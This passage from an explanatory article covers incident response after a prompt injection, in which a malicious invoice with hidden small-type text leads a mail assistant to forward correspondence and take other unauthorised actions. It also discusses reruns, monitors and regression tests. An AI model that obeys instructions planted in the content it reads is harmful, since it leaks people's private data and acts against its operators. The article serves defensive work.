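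The responders then search the content records of every other agent for the same invoice. They also need to search for variants, since an attacker can change a few words or the sender's name. An agent that read the invoice and did nothing visible may still have saved the instruction. The responders also need to trace which agents read the compromised assistant's output. If a finance agent read a summary the assistant wrote, they need to check that agent too, even though it never opened the invoice.

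Finally, the firm reverses what it can by moving messages back, deleting calendar entries and restoring deleted files from any backup the agent could not reach. A bank may be able to recall a payment. The firm cannot take back the forwarded correspondence, so the manager has to warn the bank, change any password or code that the messages revealed, and tell the people whose details they contained.

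The October 2026 practices do not class actions caused by prompt injection as "control incidents". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this is because they count an adversary's directions as instructions to the agent. Much of the practices' advice is still useful after an injection. For example, they advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

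### Reruns, patches and regression tests

When conventional software fails, an engineer usually tries to reproduce the fault, changes the code that caused it, and adds a regression test, which repeats the failing input after every later change. Rerunning an AI agent's session may not reproduce the failure. The model may choose different words, the provider may have updated the model, a web page may have changed, or the agent's memory may hold different notes.

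In an abstract for the May workshop held by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that investigations fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. For the mail assistant, this envelope would reasonably include the model version and its settings, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the memory, and everything the tools returned. A firm that rents its model can record the version but can't keep a copy of the model, and the provider may withdraw it before the investigation ends.

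Even a perfect envelope reproduces only the conditions of a run, not its outcome. A malicious invoice that works 1% of the time can easily fail in all of 100 reruns, and investigators would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Repeated runs can also help establish the cause. If the assistant forwards the mail in 9 of 200 runs with the small type and in none of 200 without it, the small type is very probably responsible.

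The closest equivalent to a patch is a change outside the model. The firm can remove the agent's permission to send messages, restrict recipients to the address book or require approval for new ones. An ordinary regression test then works again, because engineers can submit the recorded call to the monitor and check that the monitor blocks it every time.

A fix that retrains the model or rewrites its instructions needs a different test. The firm, or more often the developer, has to run the original attack and many variants repeatedly, compare the attack success rate with a limit set in advance, and repeat this for every new model version. Passing shows only that the tested attacks had a low success rate.

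Specialists disagree about how much incident response has to change. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a NIST report's warning that conventional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI, and says the agency plans to update its main guidance on incidents. Lambros thinks the familiar stages still apply, but that agents worsen a specific weakness in each. His view fits the mail assistant better. The firm still has to detect, contain, investigate and recover, but it can do so only if the harness was already recording what the assistant read.
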